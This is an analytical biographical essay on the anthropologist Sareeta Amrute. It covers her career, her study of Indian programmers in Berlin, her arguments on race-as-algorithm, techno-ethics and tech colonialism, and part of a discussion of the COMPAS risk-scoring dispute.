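# Sareeta Amrute: Anthropologist of Technology, Labor and Race

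## Education, university posts and current affiliation

Sareeta Amrute is an anthropologist who studies race, caste, class and work in the technology industry, mainly among people in South Asia and its diaspora. She teaches at Parsons School of Design, part of The New School in New York, where her faculty profile listed her as associate professor of strategic design and management in October 2026. Her book *Encoding Race, Encoding Class* (2016), about Indian programmers in Berlin, won two academic prizes. She was the first director of research at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute in New York that studies how data-driven technology and automation affect people.

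She is now less closely tied to the institute. Data & Society (2025) announced her as one of nine new affiliates in March 2025, and its profile page, *Sareeta Amrute*, still listed her as one in June 2026. Affiliates are outside collaborators who may join the institute's funded projects or develop new ones. Staff nominate them, senior leaders approve the nominations, and the institute reviews each affiliation every year.

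Several other websites are out of date. Critical Race Digital Studies' *Sareeta Amrute* lists her as an associate professor at the University of Washington, her position before New York. Bot Populi's *Sareeta Amrute* and Just Tech's *Sareeta Amrute* both list her as principal researcher at Data & Society, a job she started in 2021 and no longer holds.

Amrute probably still holds an affiliate title at the University of Washington, which links her to the anthropology department but is no longer her main post. In August 2026, the university's South Asia Center still listed her as affiliate associate professor of anthropology on its *Faculty* page. The anthropology department's own pages do not firmly confirm this. Her profile there has no job title, and the latest event in its biography is a prize from 2019. The department's directory, *People*, does not include her, though it also looks a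 few years old.

### From art history to anthropology

Amrute took a BA in art history at Columbia University, then an MA and a PhD in anthropology at the University of Chicago. She explained why she changed subjects in an interview with the Social Science Research Council, a New York research funder, published as *Tech, Power, and Inequality in a Global Context* (2022). She said her art history courses dealt mostly with particular Western artists and covered little of the society they painted in. Anthropology, which she had never heard of before college, studied that context.

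John Barrell's *The Dark Side of the Landscape*, a book about paintings of the British countryside, was an early influence on Amrute. As Amrute retells it, Barrell argued that the painters left signs of industrial production out of their peaceful scenes at a time when workers were losing their land and had only their labor left to sell. In graduate school she looked for writers who could treat political economy, technical objects and the history of ordinary people together. The question she took from Barrell, whose work is left out, applies quite directly to software. One of her stated aims in the Berlin book was to "re-materialize" what others had called an immaterial economy, which meant bringing the people who write code back into view.

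Amrute's method is ethnography, which involves observing and talking with people at length in the settings where they live and work. The setting can be an office in Berlin or an online platform, as in her more recent research on activists in places as far apart as South Africa, Canada and Singapore who talk to one another through encrypted technology. Ethnography is good at showing how a process works and how the people inside it understand it, but much weaker at showing how common the process is.

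The other term that runs through her writing is racialization, the process by which people come to treat a group as a race with supposed shared traits. Programmers from India have no common nature that would make them a race, but employers and colleagues can still treat them as a type of person with a type of talent. In the public conversation *Criticism Inside, Alternatives Alongside* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2020), Amrute complained that many organizations think of race only in terms of who gets left out. She wanted them to look also at hierarchy, such as who becomes a software engineer and who ends up in the service jobs that support engineers, and at value, because companies can make money from racial categories. They collect data about Black and Brown communities, use it to sort people and sell to them, and sometimes try out new products on those communities first.

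### The University of Washington

Early in her career, Amrute held academic positions at the New School for Social Research and Vassar College, as Data & Society (2018) noted when it hired her. Her later move to Parsons, part of the New School, therefore returned her to a former employer. By December 2018 she was an associate professor of anthropology at the University of Washington in Seattle.

The earliest articles that the University of Washington lists for her are from 2010. That year she published an article in *Anthropological Quarterly* on the working lives of Indian IT workers and wrote a short history of the "non-resident Indian", the Indian citizen abroad. Programmers were her main subject through these years, but she also published in *Public Culture* in 2015 on rape and the violence that followed economic liberalization, and in *South Atlantic Quarterly* in 2016 on how Americans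 talk about infant sleep. She advised the doctoral research of Kathryn Zyskowski, who wrote a dissertation on basic computer training in Hyderabad (2018); Lily Shapiro, who wrote one on factory accidents and reconstructive surgery in South India (2021); and Racquel Lee, who studied the digitizing of higher education in China.

Explaining why she added work outside the university, Amrute told the Social Science Research Council that she loved teaching, but that once she had tenure, part of her wanted to find out how to reach other kinds of audiences. Data & Society combined scholarly research with an interest in what journalists were writing about the same topic.

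She has also criticized the discipline she trained in. In the 2020 conversation at UCI, she said that a few elite universities produce most of the anthropologists in positions like hers, that the problem had grown worse since she entered the field, and that she belonged to this elite. She called anthropology departments "extremely bad" at letting newcomers change how things are done. She argued that anthropologists are newcomers during their fieldwork and then act, back in the department, as if that experience were enough for the rest of their careers. She made these remarks two years into her outside job, so they don't show why she took it. She was also still teaching, and two weeks before the conversation she had taught a class on algorithmic bias in prison sentencing.

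### Director of research at Data & Society

The researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society, which was entering its fifth year at the time of its *Annual Report 2017–2018*. The institute does empirical research on technology and tries to get its findings to the people who build and govern technology. It publishes reports, holds academic workshops and public events, and runs fellowships, according to its *Job Opening*. It had just finished its first round of strategic planning when it announced Amrute's appointment on December 5, 2018, and she started in January 2019. She was to mentor a growing team of researchers, make the research agenda more rigorous and imaginative, and work with boyd on what kind of knowledge would help people who had to make decisions about data and automation.

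Amrute gave her fullest account of the job's daily work in the 2020 conversation at UCI. Much of it was building relationships with other organizations, including Data for Black Lives and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work on race and bias in data systems. The institute was small but fairly prominent, and it could offer these partners a place to meet and resources for events. Another large part of the job was careful editing, which Amrute saw as the way to bring a researcher's ideas to readers outside the field.

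Different groups of those readers needed different things. Journalists mostly wanted help with disinformation, especially with how to report on a falsehood without spreading it. They work fast, so the institute gave them tip sheets they could read at a glance, as well as full reports.

Amrute said that with technology companies, the meetings that followed a report mattered more than the report itself. The report was a "calling card" that made a company willing to listen, and a popular book such as *Uberland*, Alex Rosenblat's study of Uber drivers, could do the same. The people at the meetings were seldom top executives; they made decisions about daily operations or worked on the company's ethics team. The institute's advice had to compete there with every other interest in the firm. Amrute added that company ethics teams were not doing a good job of enforcing their employers' commitments.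 She pointed to a researcher who had just left Google and who said the company had, in effect, resigned her.

The institute gave policymakers history and comparisons but left drafting policy to others. Amrute expected proposals for algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organization studies the likely effects of an automated system, to become prominent. Governments had long used environmental impact assessments, and her team asked what lessons from them might apply to algorithmic ones.

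This is a director's fairly candid description of her own organization. She gave no case in which a company changed a decision after one of these meetings. She disliked the nonprofit world's habit of asking for a "theory of change", an account of how a program will bring about a result. She said anthropologists believe in "the unintended consequences of intentional actions", and she would answer only with strategies that served particular interests, without promising outcomes. She also doubted that an institute like hers stood far outside the university. She preferred to call it "para-academic", because it depended on funders who wanted to back academic superstars, and those funders, the universities and sometimes the companies tended to agree on who counted as an expert. She said some of her attempts to push the institute further had failed because the organization had no way to make sense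 of them.

The project from these years that she described most warmly was "Computing in/from the South", a special section of the feminist technology journal *Catalyst* that she edited with Luis Felipe Murillo. Their *Introduction* (2020) treats the South as a method, a position from which to question the usual stories about where computing came from and where it is going. They discuss three frames, which they call developmentalist, postcolonial and decolonial, and argue that each brings out different contributions by non-Western, feminist and queer thinkers.

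Data & Society marked the publication with an event hosted by Rede Mocambos, arranged through Murillo's contacts in Brazil. Data & Society's *Computing in/from the South* describes Rede Mocambos as a solidarity network that uses information technology to connect quilombola communities (whose founders had escaped slavery), Indigenous communities and other local groups across Brazil. The event ran on Jitsi, an independent video platform, included music and went on longer than planned. By Amrute's account, it wasn't slick, but everything worked. She came away thinking that institutions like her own had come to mistake polish and tight timekeeping for professionalism.

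### Fellowships and a new program, 2021 to 2024

Data & Society had designed the job of director of research to rotate among senior academics on leave from their universities. In June 2021 the institute announced in *Announcing Our Next Director of Research; Search for 2022-24 Role* (2021) that Jenna Burrell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, would take over in August. That would make Amrute's time as director a little over two and a half years. She would stay on as principal researcher and run the Race & Tech Faculty Fellows, a group she had conceived for scholars who study how technology contributes to racism.

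From September 2021 she also had a fellowship at the Russell Sage Foundation, which supports social science research, as one of its 17 visiting scholars for 2021–22. According to the foundation's *Sareeta Amrute*, her project was about how Asian American and Asian immigrant organizations build solidarity among themselves and with other racial justice movements. She planned to look at the stories of dissent these groups share, including stories about the Movement for Black Lives, anti-Asian violence during the pandemic and caste discrimination.

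Around the same time, she helped plan the Just Tech Fellowship at the Social Science Research Council. According to Just Tech, she sat on the steering committee that informed the fellowship's creation and on the Just Tech planning committee for 2020–2021. She also edited the series "After Veillance" for the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society for computer scientists. She was still an associate professor at Washington in December 2020 but had become an affiliate by August 2022.

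Her last staff role at Data & Society was as founding director of Trustworthy Infrastructures, a program on how people build trust online. Her dates in that role are approximate. She introduced the program's theme on the institute's blog in October 2022 (Amrute, 2022, *Trustworthy Infrastructures*). Data & Society (2024) named Maia Woluchem as the program's director at the end of May 2024, so Amrute had stepped down by then.

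Amrute wrote "Trust Issues", a call for proposals from the program, with Livia Garofalo, Robyn Caplan, Joan Mukogosi, Tiara Roxanne, Kadija Ferryman and Tunika Onnekikami, according to the list of Data & Society publications that accompanies the institute's *Assembling Accountability* (2021).

### Parsons

Amrute had moved to Parsons by the 2023–24 academic year. That year she held a fellowship at GIDEST, The New School's institute for design, ethnography and social thought, to work on a second book, about activists and online security. GIDEST's *2023 Fellows* lists her as associate professor of strategic design at Parsons, and she was on The New School's faculty pages by April 2024.

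Her main collaborator there is Andrew Shea, an associate professor of integrated design at Parsons who also runs a design studio. He works on social innovation and the ethics of AI. Amrute and Shea founded the Lab for AI, Ethics, and Creative Labor, which brings students together with writers, performers and artists whose work AI is changing.

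## Race and class in the work of Indian programmers

Amrute's book on Berlin, *Encoding Race, Encoding Class* (2016), came out of fieldwork she did as a graduate student among Indian programmers in Germany on a temporary visa. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced the visa in February 2000 at CeBIT, a technology trade fair. Germans called it the green card, but unlike the American green card, it did not lead to permanent residence, and a holder who lost a job had six months to find another. Amrute counts 14,876 programmers who came on the visa. A quarter of them were Indian, the largest national group.

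The Indian programmers numbered fewer than 4,000 in a country of about 82 million, but they became a political issue. Jürgen Rüttgers, a Christian Democrat, campaigned on the slogan *Kinder statt Inder*, "children instead of Indians". Germans were already arguing about the Turkish guest workers whom West Germany had recruited between the 1950s and the 1970s on the assumption that they would go home. Public debate usually presented the Indians as better migrants than the Turks, educated and useful, but they also seemed to threaten office jobs that Germans had thought were safe.

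### The fieldwork

Amrute did eighteen months of fieldwork between 2002 and 2004 and went back to Berlin for three months in 2006. She interviewed more than fifty Indian programmers, 22 of them women, and 32 other programmers and managers, mostly from Germany, the United States and Australia. She studied most closely a core group of about twenty Indians on contracts of one to two years. She shadowed six of them at work and saw the rest in their free time.

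Much of Amrute's fieldwork depended on what access she could get to offices. Some managers worried about trade secrets. The programmers worried that a boss would see a visiting anthropologist as a waste of working time, and one reminded her that his job lasted only as long as the project. In some offices she got a single interview or one day with a manager. Amrute rightly argues that research confined to the office would tell only part of the story, but her limited access leaves the evidence uneven. She spent a lot of time in the programmers' kitchens, while what she reports of managers' opinions often comes from lunches, trade fairs and, in one case, a conversation on a plane.

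Amrute also analyzed political cartoons, advertisements and reports on white-collar work. In one newspaper cartoon, a plumber in a businessman's flooded basement says the businessman can look forward to the experts from India, while he himself looks forward to the widow burnings. In another, a beefy German attacks his computer, while a programmer drawn as Gandhi subdues his with a hunger strike. An article about computer courses in Berlin had the headline "How do I become Indian?" and a picture of a person turning from white to brown.

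Amrute thinks that in these images race has become a set of probable traits, which people might inherit or acquire by training, rather than a fixed biological fact. A German could therefore look at the Indian programmer and wonder whether to become more like him. Her readings are often sharp, but she could not trace where some of the images first appeared, and she gives little evidence of how ordinary readers interpreted them.

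### Coding as bodily work

Amrute builds on autonomist Marxism, an Italian school whose writers include Franco "Bifo" Berardi and Paolo Virno. They hold that companies now make much of their money from ideas, symbols and communication. Producing these takes cognitive labor, which is paid work done mainly with knowledge and thought. Because this work draws on the worker's personality and imagination, the worker is never quite off duty.

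Amrute accepts most of this, but she objects that the worker in the theory could be anybody. In practice, migrants on short contracts do much of the coding, and their employers see them as a type.

The work also tires them out. Mihir, a 25-year-old who fixed faulty ringtones for a cell phone company, sat comparing lines of code long after everyone else had left. Amrute describes his shoulders drooping and his skin turning sallow as the night went on, though on weekends he talked eagerly about films and food. When she calls code embodied, she means both this fatigue and the way colleagues judge a programmer's ability from skin color, accent, dress and even lunch. One manager of Indian descent was appalled that offices hid Indian workers in a back room, yet complained that they heated up food from home without thinking how it smelled to others. For Amrute, racialization happens in these offices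 when people raise the question, "is being good at programming fixed in certain kinds of bodies?"

### Prized and replaceable

Jan managed projects at a company that made software for the travel industry. He had hired two engineers from India and called what they could teach him about culture "a valuable resource". He would drop by their desks to ask why Indians worship monkeys, or what the red dot on a woman's forehead means. The programmers couldn't see what this had to do with their jobs, and some suspected the questions were a test. At a start-up, a designer named Michael told Amrute that his boss invited Indian software testers to meetings where their expertise hardly applied, because he hoped to pick up cultural knowledge that would help with the next Indian hire. Another manager, who was planning an office in India, wanted to train Indians "to be Indian but to dream in German".

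Software firms divide their work into a creative part and a repetitive part, and the Indian programmers were given the repetitive part. Amrute's informants used comparisons to explain why Indians belonged there. Rahul, an Indian computer scientist at an American university, said that Indian engineers were competent stonemasons who did not become architects. A sales director said they were car mechanics, not car designers. Years before AI began to write code, Michael said the industry's "holy grail" was to replace the Indian programmers with machine translation and volunteers who would correct its output in return for cheaper software, though he doubted this would work.

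Amrute argues that the two attitudes belong together. Being Indian makes a programmer interesting to a firm that wants to sell in India, but also gives the firm a reason to keep that programmer on repetitive work until the contract runs out. Her evidence for the first claim is good, since several managers said it openly. The second is harder to establish because people gave other reasons too, including Rahul, who blamed India's meager stipends for graduate students.

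Amrute discusses a thread on a German business forum about a program that a manager had ordered from Mumbai to update a table of financial data. The program updated the table but erased the existing data, and the programmer replied that the contract hadn't asked him to keep it. One commenter wrote that Indians "execute only like machines", which turned a complaint about one contract into a racial claim about Indians in general. Another blamed vague instructions from the German side, and pointed out that a program might record sex as m/f, m/w or 1/0, which could cause serious trouble later if nobody had specified the format. Amrute rightly treats this second comment as the exception in the thread, but it may also be the best account of what went wrong.

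### Bipin and the missing comments

Bipin, a 34-year-old from Hyderabad, was still in his office after nine one night, looking for a fault in code that somebody had failed to document. Programmers normally leave comments in their code, which the computer ignores, to tell the next person what each part is for. Without them, a growing program can become what programmers call a "ball of mud", in which nobody can change one part without affecting the rest.

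Amrute assumed he was annoyed and asked whether he would look for the culprit, but he was quite relaxed. He said clients wanted things faster than anyone could safely promise, so comments were easy to skip, and the boss mainly wanted the job done. Then he gave another reason: "You're more irreplaceable if you don't explain what you've done!"

Amrute sees a small claim to ownership in code that only one programmer understands. The company legally owns the code, but that programmer has a hold over the project and may stay on longer. She calls this "proprietary freedom" and contrasts it with the ideals of the free software movement, whose members want code to be open for anyone to use and change. When a company already owns everything its temporary staff write, she argues, holding something back can be freer than sharing it.

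In *Sareeta Amrute on her new book, Encoding Race, Encoding Class*, an interview with Gershon, Amrute called the result "inalienable code". She borrowed the idea from the anthropologist Annette Weiner, who studied treasured objects in the Pacific, such as a greenstone axe, that their holders keep out of exchange. Amrute also compared the practice to the foot-dragging of nineteenth-century factory workers.

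The scene supports less than this. Bipin describes the incentive clearly, but he was working on code that someone else had left uncommented, and he ran his own team from a fairly secure position. Nobody in the scene leaves out a comment to keep a job. His first explanation, haste, would produce the same undocumented code with no resistance involved. The incentive also isn't particular to Indian programmers, because any programmer on a short contract has it. Amrute partly concedes this when she writes that exploiting time pressure is endemic to the industry. Missing comments also make more work for the next programmer, as they did for Bipin that night.

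### Free code and visas

Code also gave the programmers a way to complain about borders. A program can run anywhere, and Mihir thought that people with his skills should be able to work anywhere too. "But we are not allowed," he said. His friend Srinu told Amrute about two Indian researchers with similar qualifications who had applied for American visas to attend a conference in New Orleans. One got a visa and the other didn't, with no explanation. Srinu asked whether her research would help solve that kind of problem, and she had to say that it wouldn't.

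Amrute develops the comparison with a short piece of Java code that a programmer in Seattle explained to her. The code hides users' information from display. As long as a setting keeps its initial value of "true", the program returns the word "[obfuscated]" in place of whatever information it receives. The setting is labeled "private", while the functions that other programs may call are labeled "public". Amrute sees this as a possible model for human freedom, in which openness and protection depend on each other. She connects it with programmers who wanted open borders and were also saving for an apartment away from their parents.

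This is a loose account of Java. Labeling something "private" limits which other parts of a program can reach it, but a person with the file open can still read and rewrite it. The programmer in Seattle was explaining how to hide data, and Amrute herself made the link to migration. Srinu's story, which involves no code, conveys the complaint about visas better.

The programmers wanted free movement for people who had earned it through skill. Amrute calls this position "profoundly elitist", though it is also a criticism of migration controls that rank people by race.

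### Middle-class hopes and life after work

In India, these temporary workers belonged to a rising middle class. Amrute treats membership in that class as something people have to keep working at, whereas other scholars have defined the class largely by what it buys. Success abroad was one way to maintain membership. Adi, who had a master's degree from Berlin and wanted to start a company, raised money from family and friends with emails headed "At the Stroke of Midnight!", a phrase from Jawaharlal Nehru's speech on the eve of Indian independence. He did not tell them what he was building, and only one person complained.

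Amrute's book begins with the disappearance of Meenakshi, a programmer who lost her job when her project ended, as Stalcup and Wilkinson (2017) point out in *Re-materializing the Immaterial Economy*. For months she dressed for the office each morning, left the apartment, and came back to search for work once her flatmate had gone. She confided in the flatmate only when the Foreigners' Office threatened to expel her, and a week later she flew home without telling her other friends. Amrute attributes her secrecy to class, since Meenakshi had a reputation as a rising programmer to protect. Her friends saw the outcome as a personal failing, though a visa rule had forced her to leave.

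Amrute uses the term eros for the pleasures of life outside work, such as food, walks and company, when the programmers set them against the ideal of hard work. She takes the term from Berardi, who took it from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, for whom it meant the life-affirming instincts that capitalist societies repress. Berardi looked for eros entirely outside this kind of work, but Amrute found it among corporate programmers, who were supposed to be model employees.

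Her best example is a failed exercise plan. Mihir and Meenakshi decided that everyone should go jogging before work, which Mihir said would improve their concentration. At 5:30 the next morning, Meenakshi and her flatmate rang Amrute's bell. About half a dozen people kept getting up early for three and a half weeks, though most of them walked. Then they grew too tired and switched to walks after work and on weekends. The programmers still hoped that walking would sharpen their minds for the office, but they also did it for pleasure. They also had long picnics, and a birthday cake at midnight on top of a wartime bunker. Meenakshi, making tea without a recipe, told Amrute that the computer was "a very stupid cook" because it could only follow instructions.

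A picnic may not be political. Mihir's explanation was, "We work so hard during the week, we should have some fun." Most people with jobs feel that way about weekends, and rest also makes them more useful at work. Amrute writes that the programmers by and large kept work out of their free time, but Mihir had a key to the office and his boss expected him in after hours and on weekends.

In her conversation with Gershon, Amrute makes a more modest claim that fits what she saw. She calls the walks "fragments of a politics of eros" because they started a discussion about what a good life would contain. She adds that such moments can easily turn into upper-caste people asserting a right to the park.

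### Race as algorithm

Amrute returned to immigrants in the industry in two later articles, "Immigrant Sensibilities in Tech Worlds" and "Bored Techies Being Casually Racist" (2020). The second compares corporate software work in Germany and the United States. She follows mostly male Indian engineers as companies make their jobs more casual, meaning temporary and easy to end, and she connects the everyday sorting of workers by race with open violence against immigrants.

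The article introduces "race-as-algorithm", which Amrute defines as a device for explaining how digital economies make race productive. It is also meant to show that race is flexible, creating classifications that change with the context. The Berlin material already contains an example, in which the input is always that a programmer is Indian but the output depends on the setting. The programmer is classified as a guide to the Indian market in a planning meeting, as someone suited to repetitive testing when a manager assigns tasks, and as a good migrant, compared with a Turkish one, in an argument about immigration.

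Race-as-algorithm concerns sorting that people do themselves, in meetings and over lunch. They could keep doing it even if every program in the office were fair. This is a different problem from biased software, where a program treats groups unequally, perhaps because of its training data, and engineers can try to correct it.

Amrute has also criticized the word "bias." In an interview with Jennings, in *Agency & Tech Colonialism*, she said it can suggest that a race-blind system would solve the problem of discrimination. It can also leave out who decided which questions a machine should answer.

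An ordinary algorithm is a definite procedure that someone can write down and check, but nobody has written down the one in this metaphor. The idea is also hard to prove wrong, because it is flexible enough to cover both admiration and contempt.

### Does race explain the pattern?

The book won the 2017 Diana Forsythe Prize, from a division of the American Anthropological Association, and the 2019 social sciences book prize of the International Convention of Asia Scholars. The reviews that Duke University Press quotes to promote it are all favorable. Carol Upadhya thought its most important contribution was perhaps its extension of autonomist Marxism, and Marja Peltola valued its attempt to bring race and class together in a study of migration. Stalcup and Wilkinson also praised it, though Stalcup knew Amrute, who thanks her in the acknowledgments. Michiel Baas was struck by how notions of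 "Indianness" run through the workplace. His word raises the question of whether "race" is the right term, since Amrute uses it to describe what managers were doing when they usually talked about nationality or culture.

Amrute defends her use of the word "race". She argues that "culture" and "ethnicity" can describe differences between groups, but "race" draws attention to the way people judge someone's inner qualities from the body. She adds that many Germans think racism belongs to the Nazi past or to neo-Nazis, so talking about culture lets people in an office rank workers by origin without feeling that they are doing so. Her argument is a good one where colleagues call Indians machinelike or say that long hours suit them.

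Race is less useful as an explanation where the visa would explain the same behavior. Three quarters of green card holders were not Indian, and Amrute did not follow a comparison group, such as Russian programmers on the same permit. If they had also hidden a job loss or seen a reason to leave comments out of their code, the short contract and the six-month rule would be enough to explain it. Mihir's low pay had a separate cause, since his office was in Potsdam, in the former East Germany, where the law allowed lower salaries.

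A sample of twenty people is enough to show that a firm may prize a worker's origins in one meeting and hold them against the worker in the next, but not how often this happens. Amrute's claim that the programmers' story is "generalizable as a fundamental condition of life in times of uncertainty" is much broader, and a group of young, mostly upper-caste graduates in Berlin in the early 2000s can't support it.

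Class and caste also divided the Indians from one another, in ways that race alone can't explain. Amrute told Gershon that Indians in upper management set themselves above the "grunt" coders by caste, how urban they were and which engineering college they had attended. Rahul, who made the remark about stonemasons, had gone to one of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology.

Caste is harder to judge because the programmers Amrute studied varied so little in it. Most were upper-caste Hindus, and only four of the fifty or more were Muslim. The fieldwork can't show how much caste mattered, but it does give glimpses. When Amrute asked whether the IT industry had improved the lives of lower castes and classes, Bipin answered at once, "Yes, definitely, it's produced opportunity." One evening Rajeshwari, Meenakshi's flatmate and a strict vegetarian, heard a party behind a neighbor's door, held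 her nose and said that Turkish people smell, then added that they were easygoing about noise.

In her essay on winning the Forsythe Prize, Amrute writes that class takes shape through race. The programmers pursued middle-class lives in an industry that valued them as a novelty but dismissed them as uncreative labor. On caste, she told Gershon that describing all Indian IT workers overseas as casteist Hindu nationalists misses what is progressive in their resistance to overwork. Her remark defends the programmers but leaves open how much caste explains. She discussed caste more fully in a later lecture, *Racist Tropes and Labor Discipline*. Microsoft's abstract for it describes caste discrimination in the global tech industry as a "cognate phenomenon" that operates within and alongside the racialization of Asian workers.

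## Ethics as attunement and the claim of tech colonialism

In her Forsythe Prize essay, Amrute also asks how the technology industry should behave. She wants a techno-ethics to guide the people who build, use and regulate technology, and she suggests three starting principles.

One of Amrute's points is that coding is labor. Technologists matter as much as the industry's other workers, she writes, including its janitors, cooks, box loaders and content moderators, but not more. She thinks engineers who see their work as special find it easier to ignore its effects on other people. A firm that took this seriously would have to accept that its whole workforce might want a say in working conditions and in what the work is for. The interests of engineers and cooks can conflict, and Amrute doesn't explain how they would settle a disagreement. In *Critical Affects*, Su, Lazar and Irani (2021) recall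 Irani's earlier research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Engineers there depend on cheap labor, which makes solidarity with those workers difficult.

Amrute's next principle is that nobody can always predict what a digital technology will do. Engineers can test whether a bridge will stand up to traffic and weather, but they can learn little about what people will do with a program by testing it. She wants firms to have sections whose job is to keep asking what a product has done to communities, especially underprivileged ones, for as long as people use it. Such a section would need the power to change the product, but she doesn't discuss this. A firm could also claim that a harm was unpredictable even though its critics had predicted it.

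The last principle is that data triggers obligations. Scientists built fields such as botany and biomedicine partly by taking plants, cell lines and bodies from colonized people without permission or payment. Amrute wants firms to treat data as something people give, which calls for something in return, and to work out the terms with the communities it comes from. A consent box isn't enough for this, because each user ticks it alone. The closest working model she has cited is Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network in New Zealand that wants knowledge held in data to stay under tribal control. However, the users of a shopping app lack the institutions that allow a tribe to negotiate. Amrute also recognizes that speaking for a community is difficult, and said in the conversation at UCI School of Social Sciences that raising up one voice always silences others.

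### Attunement

A firm could turn all three principles into a code of conduct and change little about how it operates. In *Of Techno-Ethics and Techno-Affects*, a 2019 article in *Feminist Review*, Amrute proposes that digital workers train themselves to recognize ethical problems as they emerge. She calls this attunement, a sensitivity that people build in daily work.

Amrute objects to rules partly because companies hide behind them. In *Tech Colonialism Today*, the published text of a November 2019 talk, Amrute (2020) says that ethics should be more than a list and should not serve as cover for corporate misdeeds. Another problem follows from her principle about unpredictable effects, because people write rules for the harms they already know about.

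In Amrute's account, attunement begins with people who don't quite fit the stories told about them at work. The mismatch helps them notice things that their colleagues miss. They then criticize what they have noticed, imagine another arrangement, try it out and start again, a cycle she compares to the "lather, rinse, repeat" on a shampoo bottle. In *Understanding Tech Ethics from the Ground Up with Sareeta Amrute*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, she suggested looking, for example, at who does the catering and the content moderation, and who gets to work on the parts of a product that customers see.

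An example in her talk shows what a worker might notice but not act on. Irani followed designers in India who had to build a new water filter. They discovered too much fluoride in the local water, which mattered a great deal to the villagers. But fluoride wasn't part of the project, so the designers kept improving a filter that already worked.

The 2019 article takes its cases from protests inside technology companies, including one against military surveillance work at Google and one over environmental waste at Amazon. As Su and colleagues summarize it, Amrute argues that workers come to work with histories shaped by gender, race, colonialism, immigration and disability, so they react to ethical dilemmas in ways their employers can't predict, and that these reactions can lead to collective action.

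The protesters at Google opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew it. This is good evidence that workers can change a decision, but weaker evidence for attunement, since an employee with a simple rule against helping to build weapons would have objected too. The protesters themselves asked for a rule, a clear company policy against building warfare technology. Google published principles in 2018 that excluded weapons, then dropped that pledge in February 2025. Amrute could fairly answer that a written rule lasts only as long as people keep pressing the company to honor it.

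Attunement may still be too vague to enforce. An auditor can check whether a company deleted data after thirty days, but not whether its programmers are attuned, and any company could say that they are. Two attuned people could also disagree about the same contract. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists and found that some AI ethics practices had gained legitimacy by drawing on the authority of automation and numbers, which someone defending attunement to a skeptical manager could not do.

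Amrute's best reply is that written policy and attunement serve different purposes. She told The Good Robot that policies are necessary because critics need something to point to when they hold a company to account. But she thinks most change comes from conversations and organized pressure, before and after a policy is written. Her example is Twitter, which added caste to its rules on hate speech after long lobbying by activists. For years afterward, users reporting abuse of Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, could not find caste in the reporting menu. Amrute, speaking from memory, thought the gap was more than ten years. She suspected that the policy team had too little power over the product teams.

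The Twitter story supports her claim that a policy isn't enough. It also shows why auditing is useful, since anyone with a checklist could have compared the policy with the menu in a few minutes.

Su and colleagues raise the problem that daily work can also dull people's sensitivity. They interviewed 19 American tech workers about how they dealt with public criticism of their companies. Many had learned to trust rational arguments backed by data, and to dismiss criticism that didn't suggest something to build. One researcher took users' stories to her managers, who replied that each story came from just one person. A data scientist thought his friends' complaints about colonialism and capitalism weren't real criticism, because he could do nothing about either.

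The sample is small, and 15 of the 19 came through personal contacts. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that office life will train people in attunement unless something interrupts it. Su and colleagues suggest that a shock can interrupt it, as the 2016 American election did for some workers. They also describe workers' inquiry, a practice run by the Tech Workers Coalition in which small groups at community meetings describe their jobs, their grievances and how their work makes money for the company. This account of how to acquire attunement is more specific than Amrute's. Acting on attunement is risky, though, because American law mostly doesn't protect an employee who raises ethical concerns alone.

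### The argument for tech colonialism

Amrute gave the 2019 talk as the keynote at EPIC, a conference for ethnographers who work in and around industry. She asked whether her listeners' employers were colonial. She uses "tech colonialism" for the claim that the technology industry has a colonial relationship with people outside its centers of power.

Amrute describes a colonial relationship as hierarchical, extractive and exploitative, with uneven consequences and "malevolent paternalisms". She argues that the technology industry's relationship with outsiders is colonial because it has these features. She draws them mainly from European empires, especially the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and went on to rule much of India with a private army. The company also set out to learn everything it could about the territory's people, plants, languages and politics.

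Amrute uses "hierarchy" to mean colonizers' presumption that they are superior. She cites the journalist Meredith Broussard on "techno-chauvinism", which Amrute describes as the belief of a fairly uniform group in Silicon Valley that they are the best people to run human life with a few algorithms. The anthropologist Ajantha Subramanian found a related faith in merit among upper-caste engineers from the Indian Institutes of Technology. Both examples concern what engineers believe about themselves, but people in many professions think highly of themselves without ruling anyone.

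Her evidence of extraction is more concrete. Hardware needs mined minerals, and the historian Nathan Ensmenger has traced the elements that go into computing devices. Companies also collect personal data from people who go online or register for state benefits and have little choice about the terms. She also cites Cori Hayden's research on American drug companies that use botanical knowledge from Mexico, but that research concerns a different industry.

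On exploitation, Amrute relies on several studies of work that customers rarely see. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri describe people around the world who do small online tasks for low pay, under arrangements that make it hard to organize. Alex Rosenblat found that Uber classified its drivers as customers but managed them through incentives and penalties, as an employer would. Amrute also mentions body sensors that firms sell as safety equipment but employers can use to make people work faster. Exploitation is probably her best-supported premise. But she defines colonial exploitation as labor that depends on the state's power to use violence, directly or through pressure on weaker states, and she doesn't show that Uber or online piecework depends on such force. The closest case in her own research is the German visa, under which the state could expel programmers who lost their jobs.

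Amrute discusses uneven consequences together with malevolent paternalism. Consequences are uneven in a colony because the subjects bear the risks of new technology while people at the center get to be the inventors. The paternalism lies in offering solutions for the good of the colonized without letting them take a full part in the design. For uneven consequences, Amrute cites Ruha Benjamin on sensors worn by prisoners, and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on facial recognition. She says the technology "cannot recognize melanin", which overstates Buolamwini and Gebru's finding. They tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Amrute says less about paternalism, though the water filter would have been a good example.

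### The COMPAS dispute

Amrute's other example of uneven consequences is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. She says the news organization ProPublica found it little more accurate than a coin flip, and more likely to rate Black defendants as high-risk than white ones.

ProPublica's 2016 study covered about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The software's predictions were correct about 65 percent of the time. Of the people it rated as medium or high risk, 61 percent were arrested again within two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had rated 45 percent of Black people as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white people.

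Northpointe, the developer, answered that a given score meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a higher rating were arrested again.

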